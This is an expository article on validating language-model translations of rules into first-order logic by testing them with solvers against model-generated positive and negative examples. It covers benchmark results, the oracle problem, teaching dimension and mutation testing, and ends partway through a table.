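# Checking a language model's formalization of a rule against examples the model generates

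## Background: turning a rule in words into a formula

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formulas or programs that a machine can check. Large language models have made it practical across a wide range of subjects. Given the rule "only students can be enrolled in courses", a model can write a *formalization*, a formula meant to require exactly that. The same model can also describe a few concrete situations, or *instances*, that the rule allows (positive instances) or forbids (negative instances). A separate program then tests whether the formula accepts the positive instances and rejects the negative ones. This test, the *instance check*, requires no reference answers. However, a model that misread the rule when writing the formula may misread it the same way when writing the instances.

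### Why anyone bothers with formulas

Language models that reason in words make mistakes, and they tend to make more on complex problems. A logical solver applies fixed rules of inference, so its conclusions always follow from its input. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which a model that wrote formulas for a solver did better on multi-step logic problems than a model that answered directly. Most of those experiments date from 2023, and models have improved enormously since, so the reported size of the advantage is out of date. The solver's guarantee still holds, and it attracts people who work on legal reasoning, software verification, and AI safety proposals that depend on formal proof.

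The solver's guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) identifies the translation as the weak point of solver-assisted reasoning. Z3, a widely used solver, produces the correct answer to a puzzle if the constraints it receives are correct, but language models can make serious mistakes when writing those constraints. The solver's reasoning is then still valid, but its answer is wrong because the formula is wrong.

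### One rule, three formulas

The usual target language is first-order logic. Its formulas combine statements about individuals, such as Student(Ana), using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). They can also contain two *quantifiers*, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("for some", meaning at least one). If a department has two people, Ana, who is a student, and Ben, who is not, then ∃x Student(x) is true because of Ana, and ∀x Student(x) is false because of Ben.

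The enrolment rule is a running example of Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, who write it in a specification language named Alloy. In the notation of first-order logic, a correct version is

Formula A: ∀x (∃c Enrolled(x, c) → Student(x))

For every person x, if there is some course c in which x is enrolled, then x is a student. Turn the arrow round and the result is

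Formula B: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃c Enrolled(x, c))

which requires every student to take at least one course and puts no limit at all on who else may take one. A subtler mistake gives

Formula C: ∀x (Professor(x) → ¬∃c Enrolled(x, c))

or "no professor takes a course". Cunha and Macedo's own students wrote this wrong version more often than any other, because some of them took for granted that a professor cannot also be a student. The example permits a person to be both, or neither. Formula C has plenty of company: the exercises on Alloy4Fun, a teaching website, have yielded 161 wrong formalizations of this seven-word rule, no two of them logically equivalent.

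A parser, which checks whether a formula follows the grammar of its language, accepts all three formulas because their brackets match and every predicate has the right number of arguments. Their difference in meaning shows only in particular situations, where one formula is true and another is false. Each situation in the table below contains a single person.

| Situation | The rule | Formula A | Formula B | Formula C |
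|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a student, takes Logic | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| Ana, a student, takes nothing | allows | allows | forbids | allows |
| Ben, a professor but no student, takes Logic | forbids | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Cara, both student and professor, takes Logic | allows | allows | allows | forbids |
| Dan, neither student nor professor, takes Logic | forbids | forbids | allows | allows |

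Formula B is *over-permissive* because it allows something the rule forbids, and *over-restrictive* because it forbids something the rule allows. Formula C has both faults too, but anyone who considered only Ana and Ben would not notice them.

Formalizations can also get quantifiers wrong. Raza and Milic-Frayling use a puzzle from the American law school admissions test about technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. One of its conditions is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A correct formula covers all types of machine: ∀m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m)). With ∃ in place of ∀, the formula requires only that there be *some* type they do not both repair. Stacy and Yolanda may then both repair televisions, as long as they do not both repair radios. The program still runs and the solver returns an answer, with no indication that the formula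 is wrong.

### What the solver does

These solvers are mostly SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a set of formulas can all be true together. As *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) explains, a solver returns SAT (satisfiable) if some interpretation makes every formula true, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does. A solver can run out of time on a hard problem, but short rules seldom cause this. In the paper's study of Texas traffic and wildlife law, every query finished in under a second.

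Suppose the solver receives Formula A together with two facts, ¬Student(Ben) and Enrolled(Ben, Logic). Formula A implies that Ben is a student because he is enrolled, which contradicts the first fact, so the solver returns UNSAT. This means the situation is impossible under Formula A. With Formula B, the solver returns SAT, because Formula B only restricts what students do and Ben is not a student.

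Other questions can also be answered by checking satisfiability. A conclusion follows from premises if the premises together with the negation of the conclusion are UNSAT. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is UNSAT, where ↔ means "if and only if". If it is SAT, the solver can give a counterexample, a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. Ana with no courses is one counterexample for Formulas A and B. Alloy's own analyser searches only up to a stated size, such as two people and two courses, so if it finds no example, a larger one may still exist.

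### More than one right answer

A sentence rarely has a single correct formula. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam." One formula treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Another uses a single property, PassedSomeExam(x), which can't express *which* exam a student passed. A third includes grades and counts an exam as passed if the grade is sufficient. Any of these can be correct, depending on what else people will want to express. The names in a formula also have no meaning in the logic itself, so Cube(x) could just as well mean "x is a room".

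For this reason, the survey defines the task relative to a vocabulary, the intended meaning of each word in it, and any background assumptions. A formula is correct if, under those meanings and assumptions, it is true exactly when the original sentence is. An instance used to test a formula must therefore use the formula's vocabulary with the same meanings, or the solver's result won't show whether the formula is correct.

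Current models translate well when the task supplies the vocabulary. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), an overlapping group of researchers at the University of Udine showed that leading dialogue models have strong translation skills, and argued that flaws in earlier datasets and test protocols had misrepresented their abilities. The survey draws the same conclusion for frontier reasoning models. But good average performance is of limited help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular formula. Most systems that check their output check its syntax, sending the parser's error messages back to the model until the formula is syntactically valid. Brunello and colleagues call checking the meaning an open challenge, beyond the reach of standard theorem provers, because the rule that the formula must be compared with is in words.

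### Validation and the missing answer key

Software engineers divide this problem into *verification*, which establishes that a program meets its specification, and *validation*, which establishes that the specification describes what people wanted. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm (1984) with summarizing verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" Solvers and proof checkers are verification tools. Cunha and Macedo point out that validation lies on the border between the formal and the informal and requires human judgement, so no one can automate it completely.

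In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats the validity of the proof and the correctness of the statement as separate criteria. Several independent proof checkers confirmed that the proof was valid. People had to judge whether the statement was correct, and experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two comparison tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

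That case had a *reference formalization*, a formula that people already knew was correct. A university's enrolment rules don't have one, and if somebody had written and vetted one, nobody would need the model's version.

In software testing this is the *oracle problem*. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the "ground truth" as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". When specifications and other documents don't settle what is correct, the only remaining source of information is a person. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes the same point about formal specifications, for which there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In Lahiri's example,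 a user asks for duplicates to be removed from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that occurs twice. Both readings are sensible, and only the person who made the request can choose between them.

Experts can miss errors when they read a formula. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because the formula has "if … then" where it needs "if and only if".

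Researchers who study instance checks avoid the oracle problem by using exercises that have a reference formalization. Alloy4Fun, for instance, has a hidden correct answer for each exercise, so researchers can count how often a check passes a wrong formula. Such references take experts a lot of time to write, and they are not always right. According to the survey, part of FOLIO, a benchmark that experts wrote by hand, has a high rate of ambiguous or incorrect formulas, and these errors can substantially skew a model's measured performance.

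### Related checks and older habits

Several other checks also need no reference. Voting collects many formalizations of the same rule and keeps the most common one, which can be a recurring misreading. In self-refinement, a model criticises and revises its own work without an outside tool to check it. Back-translation turns the formula back into words for comparison with the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues also formalize those new words and have a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Unlike all of these, an instance check gives the model two different tasks, writing a general formula and generating particular cases, and has a solver compare the results. Raza and Milic-Frayling named their version "semantic self-verification".

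The idea is much older than language models. In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the program. Cunha and Macedo recommend the same order for specifications. The writer first works out with subject experts what the specification should accept and reject, then writes those cases down and reruns them after every revision. Writing the cases by hand is laborious and error-prone, so Cunha and Macedo tried having GPT-5 write them.

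Raza and Milic-Frayling say they were inspired by school algebra, where teachers encourage pupils to try example numbers in an equation they have just set up. In the classic demonstration that people need this advice, students write an equation in S and P for the sentence "There are six times as many students as professors at this university". The correct answer is S = 6P. In a 1981 study by Clement, Lochhead and Monk, summarised by Thomas (1994), 37% of the students answered incorrectly, and two-thirds of those wrote 6S = P. Like Formula B, the reversed equation is grammatical, but trying it with one professor and six students exposes the error, since 6 × 6 is not 1. *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation* (1983), a series of six studies, found that one of the main sources of the mistake was that students did not think to check the equation.

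In *POETIC*, Kim, Phang and colleagues interviewed ten engineering students about problems of this type and suggested that they write a few pairs of numbers, such as S = 6 and P = 1, before the equation. Every student wrote correct pairs, but most then wrote a wrong equation. Six of them used the pairs to notice that something was wrong and eventually reached a correct equation. Another student saw that the numbers and the equation disagreed, and changed the numbers first.

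## How the check works, step by step

Raza and Milic-Frayling designed semantic self-verification for multiple-choice logic puzzles. The system takes a question in words and returns an answer, along with a yes-or-no mark for whether the check passed. A solver, rather than the language model, checks the model's formalization of each rule against examples the model generated. The system marks the answer as verified only if every example gives the expected result.

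### A program in labelled parts

The law-school puzzle about the repair shop has six technicians (Stacy, Urma, Wim, Xena, Yolanda and Zane) and three types of machine (radios, televisions and VCRs). Each technician repairs at least one type. The puzzle then gives six rules, or *constraints*:

- Xena and exactly three others repair radios.
- Yolanda repairs televisions and VCRs.
- Stacy repairs no type that Yolanda repairs.
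- Zane repairs more types than Yolanda.
- Wim repairs no type that Stacy repairs.
- Urma repairs exactly two types.

The question is which of five pairs of technicians could repair exactly the same types as each other.

The model first writes a program for the solver Z3 in a fixed layout:

P = P_init + C₁ + … + C₆ + O₁ + … + O₅

P_init contains the definitions, which list the technicians and the machine types, introduce the relation Repairs, and state that every technician repairs at least one type. Each C is the code for one constraint, and each O is the code for one answer option. A comment above each piece of code gives its meaning in words. If the question is what *could* be true, the code for an option tests whether the option can hold together with all the constraints. If the question is what *must* be true, it tests whether the option holds in every situation that the constraints allow.

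When a program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and corrects the code. If that fails, the model splits the puzzle into sentences and writes the code for one sentence at a time.

### Two instances for each constraint

The system reads the wording of the constraints from the comments and sends it back to the model, along with the scenario and the definitions. The prompt leaves out the code for the constraints, so the model cannot copy the logic of its formula. But if a comment misquotes the puzzle, the formula and the instances can both repeat the error.

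For each constraint, the model writes one positive and one negative instance, first as a sentence and then as code. For Stacy and Yolanda, the positive instance is that Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions. The negative instance is that both repair televisions, or in logical notation:

Repairs(Stacy, televisions) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, televisions)

This example is two facts joined by "and", with no quantifier to get wrong. Raza and Milic-Frayling contrast their method with LLM-ARC, an earlier system whose tests could be arbitrary logical expressions. In LLM-ARC, the model wrote the tests together with the program and could easily make the same mistakes in both.

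Sometimes the definitions cannot express an instance. The prompt includes the constraint "Stacy needs help repairing VCRs", which cannot be expressed with the relation Repairs alone. The model is supposed to write "NONE" here, so the solver has nothing to test for that constraint.

An instance usually describes only part of a situation. The one about televisions leaves open who repairs radios, and the solver can fill in such gaps in any way. A negative instance is harder to write because it has to break the rule no matter how the solver fills them in. For example, stating that Xena and Yolanda repair radios doesn't break the rule that Xena and exactly three others do, because the solver could add two more people. The paper's prompt shows the model an instance that avoids this by stating that the other four technicians do *not* repair radios.

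Another example in the same prompt has this flaw. The constraint is that Urma and Zane repair the same type of machine, and in the negative instance Urma repairs televisions and Zane repairs radios. But each of them could repair both types, so the solver would return SAT and a correct formula would fail the check. Cunha and Macedo avoid the problem by having GPT-5 write complete instances, which list every person, course and enrolment.

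### The test on Stacy and Yolanda

For each test, the solver receives the definitions, the formula for one constraint and one instance. It should return SAT for the positive instance and UNSAT for the negative one.

Suppose the model has written the "for some" formula:

∃m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))

This formula requires only one type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair. The solver can choose VCRs for the positive instance and radios for the negative one, so it returns SAT for both. The formula therefore fails the check on the negative instance.

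The "for all" formula must hold for every type:

∀m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))

For televisions, the negative instance makes both parts of the "and" true, so the formula is false whatever values the solver assigns to the rest, and the result is UNSAT. The positive instance is still possible, for example if Stacy repairs only radios and Yolanda repairs only televisions.

| Instance | Required result | "For some" formula | "For all" formula |
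|---|---|---|---|
| Stacy repairs radios, Yolanda repairs televisions | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Both repair televisions | UNSAT | SAT (fails) | UNSAT |

The "for some" formula is too permissive, so only a negative instance can expose it. The positive instance would expose a formula that is too restrictive, such as one that forbids Stacy from repairing radios.

The whole puzzle requires twelve such tests, two for each of the six constraints, and the program fails if any test gives an unexpected result. If each constraint had a 95% chance of passing both its tests, independently of the others, all six would pass only about 74% of the time.

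### One constraint at a time

The solver tests each constraint with the definitions but without the other constraints. If it used the whole program, the other constraints could make a correct constraint fail the test or a wrong one pass.

The positive instance "Stacy repairs televisions and Yolanda repairs radios" obeys the rule about Stacy and Yolanda but is impossible in the full puzzle. Yolanda already repairs two types, and Zane has to repair more types than she does, so she cannot also repair radios. With all six constraints in place, the solver would return UNSAT, and the correct formula would seem wrong.

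A wrong formula could also seem right if the solver tested it together with the rest of the puzzle. For the negative instance "Stacy and Yolanda both repair radios", the solver would return UNSAT even with the "for some" formula, because Yolanda cannot repair radios in the full puzzle. When the solver tests the constraint by itself, it returns SAT, which shows that the formula is wrong.

Since every test includes the definitions, a positive instance can also expose a mistake in them. In one example from the paper, the definitions allow each technician to repair *at most* one type of machine, but the puzzle requires at least one. The solver then returns UNSAT for "Urma repairs radios and VCRs", even though the formula for the constraint being tested is correct.

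But these tests cannot detect a missing constraint. If the model leaves out the rule about Wim, the program contains no comment about it, so the model writes no instances for it.

### Well-formedness and the "verified" mark

A program that passes its instance tests must also be *well-formed*, meaning that it follows the prescribed layout, returns exactly one answer, and contains no degenerate formulas. Degenerate formulas include tautologies, which are true in every situation, and vacuous implications, whose "if" part is never true. "If a technician repairs nothing, then that technician is Wim" is vacuous in this puzzle because every technician repairs something.

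The single-answer requirement can expose many mistakes without anyone looking at an instance. The correct answer to the puzzle is Urma and Xena. If the program uses the "for some" formula for Stacy and Yolanda but is otherwise correct, the solver also accepts two other pairs: Stacy and Urma, and Wim and Xena. It reports no error, but getting three answers to a question that should have one shows that something is wrong.

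Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, measured the effect of this requirement on AR-LSAT, a set of 230 such law-school questions. They had GPT-4 write one program per question and discarded every program that didn't return exactly one answer. Programs for 43.3% of the questions survived, and 84.1% of their answers were correct. With GPT-4o, 44.6% survived and 89.4% of the answers were correct. Raza and Milic-Frayling do not report the precision of their well-formedness test alone, so we can't tell how much of their result is due to the instances. This matters for uses of the check where there are no answer options to count, such as formalizing a university's enrolment rule.

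If a program passes all these tests, the system returns the program's answer marked "verified". Otherwise, the system can repair the program or generate new ones, and it stops at the first that passes. If none passes, it returns the first answer it found, without the mark. If no program runs, the model answers in words, also without the mark. An unverified answer may still be correct, since a bad instance can cause a correct program to fail.

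### Results on five datasets

Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the system on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **AR-LSAT** contains analytical reasoning questions from real law-school admissions tests, with five options each.
- **FOLIO** contains reasoning problems in everyday language. The options are true, false and unknown.
- **LogicalDeduction** gives clues about the order of several objects.
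- **PrOntoQA** contains artificial problems about fictional creatures ("Each dumpus is a vumpus"), with the options true and false.
- **ProofWriter** gives short lists of facts and rules, again with the options true, false and unknown.

In the table below, accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. Coverage is the share of questions that passed the check, and precision is the share of those that the system answered correctly. An arrow shows the change after the researchers corrected labels in the datasets.

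| Dataset | Questions | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 coverage | GPT-4 precision | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 coverage | GPT-3.5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% → 100% | 28.3% | 0% | – |
| FOLIO | 204 | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% → 100% | 59.3% | 1.5% | 100% |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% | 48.3% | 0% | – |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 72.8% | 4.2% | 95.2% |
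| ProofWriter | 600 | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% → 100% | 72.5% | 16.2% | 94.8% → 95.9% |

On AR-LSAT, GPT-4 scored 33.3% when it answered directly and 35.1% when it reasoned step by step in words. Logic-LM, an earlier system that also used a solver, scored 43.0%. The new system scored 71.3%, and much of the improvement came from repair and repeated sampling. With GPT-3.5, Logic-LM was more accurate than the new system on FOLIO and LogicalDeduction.

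The claim of perfect precision depends on corrections to the dataset's labels. With GPT-4, ten answers passed the check but disagreed with those labels. Raza and Milic-Frayling concluded that the labels were wrong in all ten cases.

Three of these were AR-LSAT questions, so the researchers could consult the original test's official answers. Ni and colleagues later audited the AR-LSAT labels and changed eight of them, including the same three, which is good independent support. Raza and Milic-Frayling didn't mention the other five wrong labels. If any of those five questions passed the check, its answer must have matched the wrong label, because otherwise it would have shown up as a disagreement. This would take an unlucky coincidence, so probably none of them passed.

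The FOLIO case is about whether Marvin is an alien. According to the puzzle, people from Earth are human and therefore not aliens, people from Mars are aliens, and "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars". The puzzle doesn't settle where Marvin is from, so the answer should be "unknown", but the label is "false". Raza and Milic-Frayling suspect the cause is a wrong formula in the dataset, under which Marvin is from neither planet. A positive instance in which Marvin is from Earth and not from Mars would have exposed the error.

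The remaining six cases come from ProofWriter, which labels them "unknown" although each has a definite answer. In one, Gary is not white, kind things are white, and nice things are kind, so Gary is not nice. All six proofs assume the opposite of the conclusion and derive a contradiction, so the labels may come from a procedure that applies rules only in the forward direction.

### The weight of a perfect score

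Some of these results rest on few questions. On AR-LSAT, for example, 21.7% of 230 questions is only 50. If the true error rate among passed answers is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is about 22% if the error rate is 3%, and 5% if it is 5.8%. At the usual 5% significance level, no errors in 50 is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

The next table gives the same limit for each dataset, using the corrected labels. The last column uses the original labels and shows how often GPT-4's answers were correct when they did not pass the check, calculated from the published percentages.

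| Dataset | Passed the check | Disagreed with original label | Wrong after corrections | Upper limit on error rate | Accuracy without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 50 | 3 | 0 | 5.8% | 65% |
| FOLIO | 51 | 1 | 0 | 5.7% | 75% |
| LogicalDeduction | 131 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 82% |
| PrOntoQA | 330 | 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 451 | 6 | 0 | 0.7% | 96% |

Altogether, 1,013 answers passed with no known errors. However, 781 of them are weak evidence that the check works, because they come from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, where the system was nearly always right anyway. On PrOntoQA, every answer was correct whether or not it passed, so passing gave no information about correctness.

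AR-LSAT is a much better test. The system got 66 of the 230 questions wrong, so 50 answers chosen at random would include about 14 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers that passed, three were wrong by the original labels and none by the corrected ones. The mark clearly separated more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but it may have done so partly by selecting easy questions. A simply worded puzzle is easier to formalize, and its instances are easier to write, so its answer would tend to be correct and to pass even if the instances never exposed a mistake.

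The 6% limit also assumes that the 50 questions are independent, which they probably aren't, because law-school puzzles come with several questions about the same rules. Two of the three relabelled questions belong to the same puzzle. If the model misreads one of a puzzle's rules, it may do so in every question about that puzzle, so 50 questions provide less evidence than 50 separate puzzles would.

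GPT-3.5 is a harder test of the check because it made many more mistakes. Of its 121 answers that passed, five were wrong even after the label corrections, an error rate of about 4%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 9%. Raza and Milic-Frayling report an average precision of 97%, but this average gives the three passes on FOLIO as much weight as the 97 on ProofWriter. Answers that passed were still more reliable than GPT-3.5's answers overall. On PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, it answered more than a quarter of all questions incorrectly, but only about one in twenty of those that passed.

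All these figures concern answers, and a wrong formula can produce a correct answer. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared 950 formalizations that language models had written for 197 problems with reference formalizations. In 260 cases the solver gave the same verdict for both, although the two were not logically equivalent. For instance, reversing a "greater than" sign can change the meaning of a set of constraints and still leave it satisfiable. These formalizations had not been through an instance check, so the figure is not an error rate for semantic self-verification, but it does show that some of the 1,013 correct answers could have come from wrong formalizations.

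### Newer models and later systems

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and today's models are far better at these puzzles. Ni and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model released in 2026, answered 220 of the 230 AR-LSAT questions correctly (95.65%) by reasoning in words, without a solver. Errors in the dataset may explain most or all of the ten misses, since the audit found eight wrong labels and a ninth question that did not match its puzzle. The researchers' own solver-based system scored 93.91% with GPT-5.2 and 95.65% with Gemini 3 Flash.

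AR-LSAT is therefore no longer much use for evaluating the check, because the best models give hardly any wrong answers for it to catch. No one seems to have published a repeat of the five-dataset experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, on these or harder questions. The survey by Brunello and colleagues covers voting, model judges and back-translation as ways to check meaning, but does not describe an instance check.

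Several recent systems check formalizations in other ways. *VERGE* (2026) uses a solver to test whether several candidate formulas are equivalent to one another. *FOL-Proof* (2026) generates permissible translations of the English sentence and tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. It returns one of four verdicts instead of a yes or no, to distinguish a formula that matches no permissible translation from one the system couldn't judge. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to estimate, from only the problem and the code, whether a formalization is correct.

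The closest successor is Cunha and Macedo's experiment with GPT-5, but in that experiment people wrote the formalizations. It therefore cannot show whether a model repeats its own mistakes in the instances, though it does measure how many wrong formalizations the instances expose. The experiment used 43 rules from four Alloy4Fun exercises and thousands of wrong attempts to formalize them. Generating three positive and three negative instances for every rule cost $3.56, or less than 1.5 cents per instance.

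Cunha and Macedo also tried one positive and one negative instance per rule, as Raza and Milic-Frayling do. They counted only rules for which both instances were correct. Even so, on average, 38% of a rule's wrong formalizations passed both tests. With five instances of each kind, the average fell to 6%.

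## What a set of instances can and cannot rule out

A wrong formula passes the instance check when it agrees with the rule on every instance. The *discriminating power* of a set of instances is the share of wrong formulas that it detects. Even if every positive instance obeys the rule and every negative one breaks it, a small set can leave many wrong formulas undetected.

### Each kind of instance exposes one kind of error

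A test of a formula needs both positive and negative instances, because only positive ones can expose a formula that is too restrictive and only negative ones can expose one that is too permissive. A formula that is true in every situation passes every positive test, and a formula that contradicts itself passes every negative test. *Preference-based Teaching* (2017) shows more generally that examples of one kind cannot identify every concept in a collection if one of the concepts contains another. For instance, a formula that forbids Stacy and Yolanda from sharing televisions, but lets them share other machines, allows everything the correct formula allows and more, so no positive instance can distinguish the two.

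Some checks can detect a specification that excludes too much, but not one that allows too much. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write specifications of Java methods from test code and records of what the methods did. A separate program then compared each specification with the recorded behaviour and with what the method's code could do within a fixed limit, looking for behaviour that the specification wrongly excluded. Specifications for 11 of the 22 methods passed. An empty specification would have passed too, because it excludes nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore describe a passing specification as a validated candidate, not a complete specification, and leave its strength to a separate assessment.

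### Instances that describe only part of a situation

The solver can fill in whatever an instance leaves open, so a formula passes a positive test if it permits at least one way of completing the instance, but passes a negative test only if it forbids every way. The difference is large even in the repair-shop puzzle. Stacy and Yolanda each repair at least one of three types of machine, which gives seven possibilities for each of them and 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. The rule that they share no type allows 12 of these and forbids the other 37.

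The negative instance "Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions" covers 16 of the 37 forbidden combinations. A formula that allows any of the 16 fails the test, so this short instance rules out the same formulas as 16 complete ones would.

The positive instance "Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions" also covers 16 combinations, but the rule allows only three of them. A formula passes if it permits any of the 16, including one that the rule forbids. The negation of the rule, "Stacy and Yolanda have some type in common", passes because the solver can find a combination in which Stacy also repairs televisions, so only the negative instance reveals the error.

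Adding facts to a positive instance helps it rule out more wrong formulas. For example, "Stacy repairs only radios and Yolanda repairs only televisions" leaves a single combination of who repairs what, and the opposite formula forbids it. Adding facts to a negative instance has the reverse effect. "Both repair televisions and radios" covers only four combinations, so fewer wrong formulas fail on it.

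Brief negative instances therefore expose more errors, but they are also more likely to have a completion that obeys the rule. Cunha and Macedo's complete instances avoid this risk, though each tests only one situation. GPT-5 nearly always wrote its instances in full. Cunha and Macedo found one incomplete instance in three runs of 258, and some of its completions met the requirements while others did not.

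### Counting the formulas that remain

The formula that forbids sharing only televisions is

¬(Repairs(Stacy, televisions) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, televisions))

It passes both original tests. The positive instance is possible under it, and the negative instance contradicts it directly. But it would let Stacy and Yolanda both repair radios.

There are eight formulas of this kind, one for each set of machine types on which sharing could be forbidden, from none of the three to all of them. The positive instance doesn't rule out any of the eight. Each negative instance halves the number that remain:

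| Negative instances used | Types on which a remaining formula may forbid sharing | Formulas left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any set of types, including none | 8 |
| Both repair televisions | Televisions, with or without each of the others | 4 |
| The same, plus both repair radios | Televisions and radios, with or without VCRs | 2 |
| The same, plus both repair VCRs | All three | 1 |

All three negative instances are necessary. For example, the formula that omits only VCRs fails only on the VCR instance. A single instance in which Stacy and Yolanda both repair all three types could not replace the three, because any formula that forbids sharing on at least one type would return UNSAT, as required. Only the formula that forbids nothing would fail.

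These eight are a tiny selection. A formula about Stacy and Yolanda could in principle allow any subset of the 49 combinations, which gives 2⁴⁹ possible meanings, or about 563 trillion. The two original instances eliminate all but one in 66,000 of them, leaving about 8.6 billion, of which one is correct.

Fifteen instances would be enough to identify the correct meaning. Three are the negative instances, which together cover all 37 forbidden combinations, and the other 12 are positive, each describing a different permitted combination in full. But nearly all of the 8.6 billion wrong meanings are bizarre. One, for example, allows a combination only if Stacy repairs nothing but VCRs and Yolanda nothing but radios, with one arbitrary exception. In practice, the instances need to exclude the mistakes that a model is likely to make.

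### How many examples identify a concept

Learning theory has a name for the number of examples needed. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagine a helpful teacher who wants to convey one concept out of a known class by choosing labelled examples. The teacher succeeds when only the intended concept fits all of them. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the number of examples required for its hardest concept:

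TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of the size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits

Identifying one of the eight formulas about sharing machines can take three instances, though some need fewer. For example, if the rule forbade sharing only televisions, one negative instance ("both repair televisions") and one positive instance ("both repair radios and VCRs") would identify it.

The teaching dimension depends heavily on which alternatives the class contains. Suppose that a valid application must be signed and paid for, and that there are three examples: an application with both is valid, one that is only signed is invalid, and one that is only paid for is invalid. If the formula can only join properties with "and", these examples are enough to identify the rule. If other connectives are possible, "signed if and only if paid for" also fits all three. Ruling out that formula requires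 a fourth example, an invalid application that is neither signed nor paid for.

According to *Modal Fragments* (Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026), n + 1 examples are enough to identify any formula over n yes-or-no properties that uses only "and". If the formula can use "and" and "not" freely, all 2ⁿ possible examples are necessary. For ten properties, that is 11 examples versus 1,024. Even without "not", formulas of moderate size built from "and" and "or" can require exponentially many examples, as Servedio showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (2001).

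Many rules simply combine a few conditions, and these need few examples. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* quotes a result of Goldman and Kearns for such rules: if r of the n properties matter, the teacher needs r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if that is fewer. A rule that depends on three of a hundred properties therefore needs five examples. Two positive examples that agree only on the relevant properties show that the others don't matter. One negative example for each relevant property then shows that the rule requires it.

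Hidden exceptions take many more instances to rule out. Suppose a rule lets all six technicians use a workshop, and each of six wrong formulas excludes a different technician. A positive instance in which Urma uses the workshop rules out only the formula that excludes Urma, so the teacher needs six instances. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of wrong concepts. Only the rule with no exceptions is hard to teach in this class. If the true rule were that everyone except Zane may use the workshop, a single negative instance about Zane would identify it.

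Finding the fewest instances that expose all the wrong formulas is also hard, even with a complete list of those formulas. Each instance exposes some of them, so this is the *minimum set cover* problem. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, use it to prove that finding the smallest set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

A model that writes instances for a check also has less information than Goldman and Kearns's teacher, who knows the right concept and every alternative to it. The model can use only its interpretation of the rule and a guess about what might go wrong.

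### Testing the instances with deliberate mistakes

Programmers can find out which errors their tests would detect without knowing which errors the program contains. In *mutation testing*, they make small changes to the program and run the tests on each altered version, or *mutant*. A test "kills" a mutant if its result differs from its result on the original program. The share of mutants killed is used to measure the tests' quality.

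*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) describes the goal behind this approach, which is to find a finite set of test data such that any program that handles it correctly is correct on all inputs, provided that the program is not "pathological". Without that proviso, a program could handle all the test data correctly and still fail on other inputs. A teacher needs a limited class of concepts for the same reason.

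The method works for formulas too. Here are six mutants of the correct formula for Stacy and Yolanda, ∀m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m)), with the results of the two original tests:

| Change | What the mutant requires | Positive test (should be SAT) | Negative test (should be UNSAT) | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
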